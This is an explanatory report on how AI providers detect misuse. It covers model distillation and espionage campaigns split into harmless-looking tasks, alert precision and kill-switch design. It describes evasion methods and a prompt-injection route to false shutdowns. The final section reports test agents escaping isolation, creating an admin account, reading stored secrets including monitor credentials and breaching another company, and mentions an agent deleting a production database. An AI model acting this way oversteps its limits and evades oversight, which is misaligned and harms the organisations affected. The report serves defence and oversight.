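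| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gives a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
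| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

For SenseTime and for MiniMax's later activity, Anthropic gives no count of exchanges.

The main signal in February was repetition. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Many prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is useful for training another model.

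Honest customers can produce similar traffic. A company that extracts totals from invoices may send the same template a million times, and a university testing a model's reasoning may ask it to explain thousands of answers. Repetition can justify a closer look at an account, but it doesn't show what the customer will do with the responses.

Total volume isn't a good guide to individual accounts either. The February figures average about 690 exchanges per account, which a programmer's agent could make in a few days of ordinary work. In the operation with 5,380 accounts, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts may have been much busier than others, but no sensible limit on volume would stop an account that sends six requests a day.

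Those 300,000 requests were also genuine. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, while Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. A classifier applied to these requests would detect people doing their normal work. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so the provider had no SenseTime traffic to detect for those exchanges.

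Anthropic has some evidence that detection worked, because it found MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden switch is weak evidence of misuse by itself, since honest customers also move to new models.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes over 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning in the language of each question. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but does not say how many prompts arrived before the systems reacted. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

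The copying continued after Anthropic detected it. All three laboratories from February reappear in the September report. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The larger figures in September could reflect more copying, better detection or both. Anthropic also has an interest in how readers interpret them, because it sells the models and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It describes its evidence but has not published the account records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

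### Linking accounts

Suppose an ordinary account sends 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 100. A distiller runs 100 accounts that average 230 requests each. Each account is only 0.3 standard deviations above normal. If the provider knows that the accounts belong together, it can score their total instead. For k independent accounts, each with an excess of δ and a standard deviation of σ, the score is

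z = kδ / (√k σ) = √k (δ / σ) = 10 × 0.3 = 3.

Linking 100 accounts therefore multiplies the score by ten, but only if the provider links the right ones. If it can only narrow the group down to 10,000 accounts, of which 9,900 are ordinary, the score falls back to 0.3.

Anthropic's evidence in February included network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. The DeepSeek accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These signals are stronger evidence together than alone, because unrelated customers often have one in common. For example, everyone in an office may use the same network address, and thousands of firms start their nightly jobs at midnight.

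Coordination between accounts doesn't establish who controls them, so Anthropic relied on other evidence for that. It used metadata to trace the DeepSeek traffic to particular researchers and matched metadata in the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's product plans.

Proxy services make links harder to interpret because they resell access to Claude through large pools of accounts, often to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba was also using. A shared account may therefore show only that two people bought access from the same reseller.

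Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This resembles NIST's sixth tenet, under which odd behaviour can trigger reauthentication. An honest customer on an unusual network can pass the check and keep using the service.

### Harmful projects made of ordinary requests

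The best-documented case of a harmful project hidden in ordinary-looking requests is an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

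The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One might scan a network, another test a password and another sort through a database. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so no copy had the full context.

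Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. Its report gives no start date, so readers can't calculate how long the group worked undetected. Detection came too late to prevent some break-ins.

At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. An honest security firm could produce both patterns while testing a client's network with the same tools. The difference is whether the target agreed to the test, and the provider doesn't have the contract that would show this. As with the changed address in ticket 7731, the record doesn't show whether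 the action was authorised.

Other operations look even more like ordinary use. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The standing instructions read like those of a normal role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

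Google describes a similar problem in malware it calls HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code and uses the response to download more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the prompt is not malicious on its own. A classifier with no information about the program that sent the prompt would probably allow it.

Events outside the model can link ordinary-looking queries to an attack. Google saw a group it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses, and soon afterwards saw the same addresses receive phishing emails. The searches alone might not have revealed misuse, since a recruiter could make the same ones.

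OpenAI used such outside evidence in its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The company banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China and used ChatGPT to write social media posts. Users in one cluster posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, while those in the other criticised US tariffs in several languages. An advertising agency might make similar requests, such as asking for dozens of short comments in different voices.

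Other material revealed what the users were doing. Some asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about avoiding detection on Facebook, and one called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI also matched text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X. It was more cautious about linking the activity to an earlier operation, because the only overlap it found was in images that both operations had shared. OpenAI doesn't say how many ChatGPT accounts were involved or how long they were active.

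OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covers operations from Russia and Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles by invented journalists to the Iranian operation. News outlets published them between July 2025 and October 2026, which suggests the operation lasted over a year. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which mentioned a fake research institute they ran in Latin America.

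Internal reports can mislead investigators too. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. CNA reports that OpenAI couldn't confirm all the operators' claims and did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

Google's latest tracker, from November 2026, describes attackers who combine several AI agents in automated attacks and resell stolen access to models. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst saying that attackers mostly still exploit known flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

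### Who or what made the detection

Providers often describe detection as the work of one system, but the cases combine several methods:

| Method | What it examines | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | Volume, timing and patterns of use | The sustained activity of GTG-1002 | Honest customers can also be unusual |
| Content classifier | The text of requests and responses | Requests for Claude's hidden reasoning | Harmful projects can consist of harmless text |
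| Account linking | Shared addresses, payments and metadata | DeepSeek's synchronised accounts | Unrelated users can share a network or reseller |
| Human investigation | Alerts, outside events and tips | OpenAI's match between ChatGPT output and posts on X | Takes time, ten days in the case of GTG-1002 |

GTG-1002 appears under anomaly scores because sustained activity exposed it, although Anthropic doesn't say which system raised the alert or publish separate results for each method. In a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic credits a combination of automated safeguards and human investigators, so an organisation that bought only an anomaly detector couldn't expect the same results.

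One case in Anthropic's September report shows why the methods need separate evaluation. A researcher used Claude to catalogue animal toxins and design new versions of them. The stated aim was new medicines, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological classifier targets known weapons that could cause catastrophes, so it let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, based on evidence about the user's location. The company concludes that text alone can't reliably establish intent in such technical work.

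A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Zhipu, for example, tried to copy cyber skills from another American laboratory's model and used Claude mainly to grade the responses. Claude's traffic alone would have shown someone grading answers to security exercises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information with other companies partly for this reason.

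None of these reports includes a miss rate, the share of real misuse that a provider fails to detect. They cover only cases the companies caught, and the companies choose the most notable of those. The 832 bans could account for nearly all the cyber misuse of Claude that year or a small part of it.

Tips from outsiders provide some information about M. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company. By then the operator was already using Claude to produce radio and news content every day. A provider could check how many of the accounts identified through such tips its own systems had already flagged. If they had flagged 30 out of 40, the miss rate for those accounts would be 25%. The rate for all misuse would probably be higher, because outsiders can report only what they notice,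 and a campaign on national radio is easier to notice than a stolen key.

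## False alarms, thresholds and what follows an alert

An operator can reduce the share of attacks a detector misses by lowering its alert threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Because harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks, false alarms can make up nearly all the alerts, even from a detector that does well in tests.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agents now handle 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which contain an attack. It installs a detector that performs as well as XGBoost did in Zavrak's test on RAS-Eval, with a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. Bayes' rule gives its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks:

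precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the base rate, the share of all sessions that contain an attack. The top of the fraction counts attacks that raise an alert, and the bottom counts everything that raises one.

| | Sessions a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 9.3 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 7,099.3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,108.6 |

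The precision is 9.3 / 7,108.6, or 0.13%, so about one alert in 770 is a real attack. At five minutes per alert, the shop would need 74 people working eight-hour shifts to read them all. On data with RAS-Eval's mix, where 86% of sessions are attacked, the same detector would have a precision of almost 99%.

Catching every attack would raise precision only to 0.14%. To make half the alerts genuine, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 10,800 harmless sessions.

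Zavrak's data could not show whether any detector reaches that rate, because RAS-Eval has only 605 harmless sessions. A detector that raised no false alarms on all 605 could still have a rate of up to 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of 0.009% would take more than 32,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. The shop produces that many sessions in eight hours, but about three of them would not be harmless, so it would have to check them first.

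The result also depends on what the detector scores. A typical session has three tool calls, so a detector that scored each call separately at the same false positive rate would raise about three times as many false alarms.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, including ten records from each of two attempted intrusions. A detector that flagged all twenty of those records would still need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. When Axelsson compared published results with the 1 in 100,000 requirement, all the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some signature detectors came close to meeting it.

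Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. Axelsson also looked for evidence of how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. They suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. By that standard, the shop's staff would stop reading alerts within days.

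Axelsson recognised that his assumptions suited short attacks better than long ones. An intruder who poses as another user for weeks leaves traces in many records, and the detector has to notice only some of them. The same is true of a thief who uses a stolen API key for three weeks, so the shop could reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious days before raising an alert. This would not work for a single redirected email, which the detector has only one chance to notice.

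### Many features, many chances to be wrong

A baseline usually covers many features, and each can raise its own alert. Consider a company with 1,000 agents that tracks 20 features for each of them. Once a day, its software flags every value more than three standard deviations from that feature's mean. If the features follow a bell curve, an honest agent's value will be outside this limit 0.27% of the time, so the company should expect

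1,000 × 20 × 0.0027 = 54

false alarms a day, even if nobody attacks it. Hourly checks would produce about 1,300. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

The average of 54 holds even if the features are related, but the alarms would then come in bursts. For example, an agent that handles twice as many tickets as usual also makes more model calls, uses more tokens and sends more emails, so one busy morning could trigger four alerts.

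To reduce false alarms to one a day from 20,000 checks, the company could raise the limit to about 4.06 standard deviations, but it would then miss more attacks. If an attack typically moves a feature by four standard deviations, the three-sigma limit catches it 84% of the time and the higher limit only 48%.

Combining the 20 features into one score per agent reduces the number of checks to 1,000. At three standard deviations, this gives about 2.7 false alarms a day. However, if the score is an average, 19 normal features can hide one very strange one.

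All these figures assume a bell curve, which real activity often doesn't follow. Without that assumption, up to one value in nine could be three or more standard deviations from the mean, so the 20,000 checks could produce as many as 2,200 false alarms. The company should therefore count how often each limit would have raised an alert on its past records instead of relying on the bell curve.

### Why anomaly detection struggles outside the laboratory

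By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations were using them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) gave five main reasons for this, which apply to agent traffic to different degrees.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding new things that matter. The evidence on agents so far supports this. When Zavrak trained a graph network on only 1% of RAS-Eval's labels (a few dozen sessions), its AUROC fell to 0.584, not much better than guessing. TraceAegis did well with normal runs alone, but only on agents with fixed workflows.

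Errors also do more harm in security than in product recommendation, where a mistake loses a shop very little. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may expose customers' data. The harm is at least as great for agents as for networks, and greater if an alert automatically stops the agent's work.

Sommer and Paxson called their third problem a semantic gap. A detector reports that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. Agent logs are easier to interpret than network packets, since an analyst can read that the agent called `export_file` for customer 5512. But the detector may not point to that call. Zavrak's XGBoost detector, for example, reduces a whole session to 1,536 numbers before scoring it, so its output doesn't show which call was suspicious.

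The fourth difficulty is that normal network traffic varies enormously, as does the behaviour of general-purpose agents. Zavrak's detectors did much worse on ATBench, which has 2,084 tools, than on RAS-Eval, which has 34. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks and session lengths, so the number of tools can't explain the whole gap. An agent with four tools and one job, like the shop's, should be easier to profile. Salesforce, which sells business software and security features for it, says in a post on analysing its logs that anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable.

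Sommer and Paxson found it hard to test detectors properly because researchers had little realistic data. Agent researchers have the same difficulty, as shown by the task leakage that Zavrak found. Axelsson suspected a similar flaw in a large test of network detectors run for the US military. Detection fell sharply when the attacks were new, but false alarms did not rise, which he thought was because the harmless background traffic had not changed between training and testing.

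A company that runs its own agents can partly overcome this last difficulty. It can replay thousands of old tickets with the tools disconnected, plant attacks in some of them, and also change the harmless ones, for example by adding a new product line. This would measure false alarms on its own kind of work much better than a public benchmark, but it would not show how attackers adapt once they know about the detector.

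### Getting useful alerts from a weak signal

Bayes' rule also shows how to combine several detectors. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × (r / f).

For the shop, the odds before an alert are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by 0.927 / 0.071, or about 13. A second detector with the same error rates would multiply them by 13 again if its errors were independent of the first detector's.

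| Detectors that must all agree | Attacks caught a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 7,099 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 504 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 36 | 18% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 74% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because an event such as a courier strike could affect the volume, sequence and content scores at once. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, precision with two detectors would be only 0.24%. The shop therefore gains more from a signal based on different information, such as the customer's login history, than from another model that reads the same log.

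Instead of setting a threshold, the shop could have its staff examine the 50 highest-scoring sessions each day. At best, these would include all 10 attacks, for a precision of 20%. But a high AUROC does not guarantee that attacks rank near the top. With an AUROC of 0.975, an attack outscores 97.5% of harmless sessions on average, which leaves about 2,500 harmless sessions above it. A few attacks with very low scores could account for much of that average, so the shop should measure how many attacks reach the top 50.

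The shop could also apply the detector only where attacks are more likely. Suppose 5,000 of its daily sessions use the refund or export tools, and 8 of the 10 attacks occur in them. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 360 alerts a day with a precision of 2%, 16 times the earlier figure. It would miss the two attacks elsewhere. Giving each agent a narrow role makes it easier to limit the detector this way, because most agents then have no risky tools. Sommer and Paxson also recommended keeping a detector's scope narrow.

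In staged review, a lightweight detector scores every session, a slower method examines the alerts, and people see only the alerts that remain. Salesforce uses several AI agents in this way to sort its own security alerts. The agents review each case from different perspectives and consider its context, because the same signal can come from an employee running a script or from an intruder. Salesforce tested the system on historical data before using it in production.

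*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compares three language models with Wazuh, which uses fixed rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for statistical changes. The researchers created 75 descriptions of login activity, some normal and some suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B did best, catching 88.2% of the suspicious scenarios, compared with 31.4% for Wazuh and 25.5% for OpenSearch. On 20 borderline scenarios, Llama caught 80%, Wazuh 20% and OpenSearch 15%.

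The published error rates imply that 51 of the 75 scenarios were suspicious, and that Llama raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal ones, Wazuh on 1 and OpenSearch on none. Llama found many more problems, but the test provides no evidence that it raises fewer false alarms. Its 2 false alarms in 24 scenarios are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 27%.

If the shop used a reviewer with Llama's error rates on its 7,109 alerts, about 600 would remain, including 8 real attacks, for a precision of 1.4%. That estimate is optimistic, because the first detector's false alarms are probably harder to judge than ordinary sessions. Another model in the study, GPT-OSS 20B, gave usable answers for only 5 of the 20 borderline scenarios; the rest did not follow the required format. An operator has to decide what happens to an alert when the reviewer gives no valid answer.

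Hostile text in a session can mislead a model that reviews alerts, just as it can mislead one that makes access decisions. An organisation can limit this risk by letting the model reorder alerts but not delete them, and by having a person check a random sample of the alerts the model ranked lowest.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and recommends analysing false alarms as thoroughly as real attacks. In the shop, this analysis might show that 2,000 of the 7,100 daily false alarms come from business customers who send their orders as long spreadsheets. Giving those customers their own baseline could remove most of these alarms, whereas raising the threshold for everyone would also hide attacks.

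### How a score changes access

An alert can inform access decisions as well as join a queue for review. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls the process that grants or denies access the trust algorithm. The document's fourth tenet allows this algorithm to use the requester's past behaviour, alongside facts such as identity and the state of the device.

NIST describes two ways to combine these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list, like the seven rules in the shop's policy. A score-based algorithm weights each input, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the policy engine can deny the request or grant less access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

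NIST gives no weights or thresholds, so the shop would have to choose its own. It might base 30% of the score on identity, 20% on the state of the agent's software and 50% on behaviour, with each input between 0 and 1. If the first two are perfect and the behaviour score drops to 0.4, the total is

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.

With thresholds of 0.6 for looking up orders and 0.8 for issuing refunds, the agent could still answer delivery questions but could not issue refunds.

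Poor weights can cancel the benefit. A hijacked agent has a valid identity and unchanged software, so it scores full marks on both. If those two inputs made up 85% of the total score, the agent would keep its refund tool even with a behaviour score of zero. The shop can prevent this by requiring a minimum behaviour score for refunds as well as a minimum total.

Restrictions also affect later scores. Once the agent loses its refund tool, it makes fewer refund calls than its baseline predicts, which may make its score even more anomalous. The shop should exclude behaviour caused by the restriction from scoring, or the agent could remain restricted long after the original problem has gone.

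The score also has to reach every service that accepts the agent's tokens. If the shop's analytics software distrusts the support agent at 10:02, a courier's tracking service may still accept its token until 10:05. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, designed the Shared Signals Framework for this situation. It works as follows:

1. The courier subscribes to security events from the shop's identity system.
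2. The shop's analytics software raises an alert about the support agent.
3. The identity system sends the courier a signed message that names the agent's session and the type of event. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines types such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a new risk level.
4. The courier's software checks the signature, finds the matching session and applies its own policy, which might be to end the session.

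The framework transmits false alarms as readily as real ones. The courier learns that the agent's risk level is now high but usually can't examine the evidence, so a mistake in the shop's baseline could interrupt work at several companies. A cautious receiver might end a session when the sender reports revoking it, but only ask for fresh authentication when the risk level rises.

### When acting on an alert is worthwhile

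*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes a dilemma that arises when intrusions are rare. Acting on every alert is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. An organisation can decide whether to act by comparing the cost of responding to a false alarm with the cost of ignoring a real intrusion.

Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, L the loss that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if

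p × L > (1 − p) × C.

When p is small, the right-hand side is almost equal to C, so the shop can compare the expected loss prevented with the cost of a wrong intervention. Suppose a successful attack costs $50,000. At a precision of 0.13%, responding to an alert prevents an expected loss of about $65. That narrowly justifies a $50 response, such as delaying a reply while the customer confirms her identity, but a $2,000 shutdown would make sense only if the probability of an attack were at least 3.8%.

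The $50 response would still cost the shop about $355,000 a day in false alarms, to prevent losses of about $463,000. But if there were 5 attacks a day instead of 10, the expected benefit would halve to about $33 per alert, and the response would lose money. It would also lose money if it came too late to prevent half the damage. This is a serious problem for detectors like Zavrak's, which score a session only after it ends.

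The shop also shouldn't use 0.13% for every alert, because that figure is an average and a session far above the threshold is more likely to contain an attack than one just over it. The shop could therefore set several thresholds, with low-effort responses at low scores and more demanding ones at high scores.

To do this, it needs to convert scores into probabilities. A detector's output of 0.99 can mean a 99% chance of attack only on data with the same base rate as the detector's training data. On RAS-Eval, the odds of an attack before seeing the score are about 6.3 to 1. An output of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by about 16. The shop starts from odds of 1 to 9,999, so the same evidence raises the probability of an attack to only 0.16%. This assumes that the output was accurate on RAS-Eval, which the shop would also have to check.

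The 2008 paper proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator decides how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting is useful if more evidence will arrive before much harm is done. If an attacker takes one extra record per ticket, waiting a day may do little harm and make the pattern much clearer. If an agent is about to email a customer's payment history, it would be better to hold that one call while the software gathers more evidence.

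### Choosing a response

The gateway or identity system can respond to an alert in several ways. The table starts with the response that disrupts honest work least.

| Response | How fast it takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | How easily the shop can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and keep more detail | At once | Storage and some privacy | Nothing to undo, apart from deleting the extra data |
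| Re-authenticate | Seconds for a program, perhaps hours for a customer | A delay, and some customers who give up | Ends when the check succeeds |
| Narrow the agent's rights | At once at the gateway | Some tasks fail or go to staff | Easy, by restoring the old policy |
| Pause the session | At once at the gateway | The customer waits, and a deadline may pass | Usually easy, but information may be out of date when work resumes |
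| Revoke the agent's credentials | At once at the gateway, later at services that accept existing tokens | All the agent's work stops | Slow, since the shop must issue new credentials and repair unfinished jobs |

The best response to an alert is usually the least disruptive one that stops the suspected attack, so the choice depends on the attack. Re-authentication can stop a thief who copied a token but lacks the private key, but it won't stop an agent following a forged notice, because the agent can prove its identity every time. Removing the agent's ability to email outside addresses would stop it from sending data to the forger. Additional logging doesn't stop an attack, but it preserves evidence and causes so little disruption that it can be used on a large share of alerts.

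Narrowing an agent's rights or pausing it can also leave work half done. If the gateway pauses an agent that has refunded a customer but not yet marked the order as refunded, another agent may issue a second refund. The shop needs to record which steps are complete and let the agent finish steps that belong together, unless one of them is the suspicious call.

Security software vendors increasingly want these responses to be automatic. At a zero trust conference covered by MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate argued that people who investigate alerts and intervene by hand may be too slow to stop an agent from leaking data. Appgate is developing a kill switch that would detect when an agent departs from its normal behaviour and quarantine it. Pillai said organisations could keep human oversight for critical systems so that false positives would not shut those systems down.

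Speed alone doesn't justify automation. The shop's detector raises a false alarm about every 12 seconds, so a switch that stopped one session each time would interrupt 7,100 legitimate sessions a day. If all the sessions used the same agent identity and the switch revoked it, the first false alarm would stop customer support altogether. The shop can safely automate responses that are reversible and cause little disruption, and reserve revocation for very strong evidence or a person's decision. While that person decides, the gateway can pause the session, since holding a call for ten minutes is far less disruptive than a shutdown.

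### Triggering a shutdown on purpose

The false alarms discussed so far have been accidental, but once an alert can stop an agent, an attacker has a reason to cause them deliberately. Older systems have a similar weakness. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock her out.

In the earlier example, the support agent made an average of 12 data exports a day, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the shop's kill switch suspends the agent at a score of 6, which corresponds to 30 exports. An attacker could open 18 customer accounts and request a copy of the data in each, bringing an average day's total to 30. Every request would be legitimate and the agent would handle each one correctly, but the last would trigger the kill switch and take customer support offline. The attacker would need no password, malware or prompt injection,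 and could repeat the attack the next day.

Prompt injection makes such an attack easier. An attacker could hide instructions in a public web page that the agents consult, telling them to look up the same order sixty times. The lookups themselves would be harmless, but the agents would all behave strangely at once, and an automatic system could shut down the whole group.

The attacker may also want the outage to make another attack easier. If the shop uses a separate agent to check refunds for fraud, shutting down that agent could let fraudulent refunds through. The attacker could also cause false alarms for weeks until the staff raised the threshold or stopped reading the alerts, and then begin the real attack. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. He also expected that wider use of detectors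 would lead to more attacks on them.

Deliberate false alarms also distort the calculation of when to respond. The 0.13% precision resulted from harmless sessions crossing the threshold by chance. If attackers can trigger as many alerts as they like, a sudden rise in alerts is weaker evidence of theft and may itself be the attack.

Several design choices can limit the damage:

- **Stop the smallest unit that contains the problem.** In the export example, the shop could pause exports for accounts opened that week and leave the agent running for everyone else.
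- **Limit automatic shutdowns.** The software might be allowed to suspend at most 2 of the shop's agents in an hour, after which a person must approve any more. An attacker who really had hijacked ten agents would benefit from this limit, so the remaining eight should lose their riskiest tools in the meantime.
- **Prepare a fallback.** If a simple order-tracking page can answer most delivery questions without an agent, a shutdown costs less, which weakens the incentive to cause one.
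- **Decide in advance how each tool should fail.** When the detector or policy engine is unavailable, the gateway could still allow order lookups under fixed rules but refuse refunds.

The shop should also test the kill switch by triggering it on a quiet day. The test would show how long existing tokens keep working at other services, which jobs are left half finished and how long the agent takes to restart. The shop could then replace the assumed $2,000 cost of a wrong shutdown with a measured one.

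## What monitoring caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

In the two weeks before AI agents from OpenAI's tests broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI's security staff received two alerts about agents in those tests. They investigated both, but the testing continued.

The other company was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained in its 26 August technical report that it was measuring the agents' hacking skills and that they went looking for outside help with their test tasks. The agents gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July.

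On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of the business PocketOS.

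The last column of the table is a judgement about which control would most likely have worked.

| Case | What the agents could reach | What the logs held | Who noticed | How long it took | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents, inside Hugging Face | 41 production servers, credentials, four private code repositories | Security data from its systems; about 17,600 actions recovered later | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Within about two and a half days | Fixing the flaws in its dataset processing |
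| The same tests, inside OpenAI | The internet and, later, 956 stored secrets | Actions, written reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's monitoring tools, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face to the link with it | Stopping the tests after the first alert |
| Medicare portal | Non-public statistics | OpenAI's records of the run | OpenAI, in a later review | About 8 weeks to log, 12 to report | A test network that could not reach the portal |
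| Anthropic's tests | Systems at three organisations | | | Three to four months from the earliest breach to disclosure | A check before each test that it could not reach outside systems |
| PocketOS | The production database, with the power to delete it | | | | A person's approval before any deletion |

### Alerts that did not end the tests

OpenAI meant each test agent to work alone, on an isolated computer with no direct route to the internet. But the agents shared an internal service called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, the agents turned the service into a message board. According to OpenAI, they did not need to exploit a software flaw, because many of them held the same credential, which let them write to the service.

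Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test called ExploitGym and discovered that its agents were passing notes through Artifactory. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

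The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. This time, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a more restricted version. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had connected the board to the alert of 27 June.

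The May sighting and the June alert are the clearest examples of warnings that reached people who could have acted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The July response was more vigorous but dealt mainly with the damaged service, and the tests that had produced the behaviour resumed two days later.

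Even an alert that led to a shutdown came too late to prevent a serious internal breach. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

Nothing in that alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion into its own systems. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether that intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

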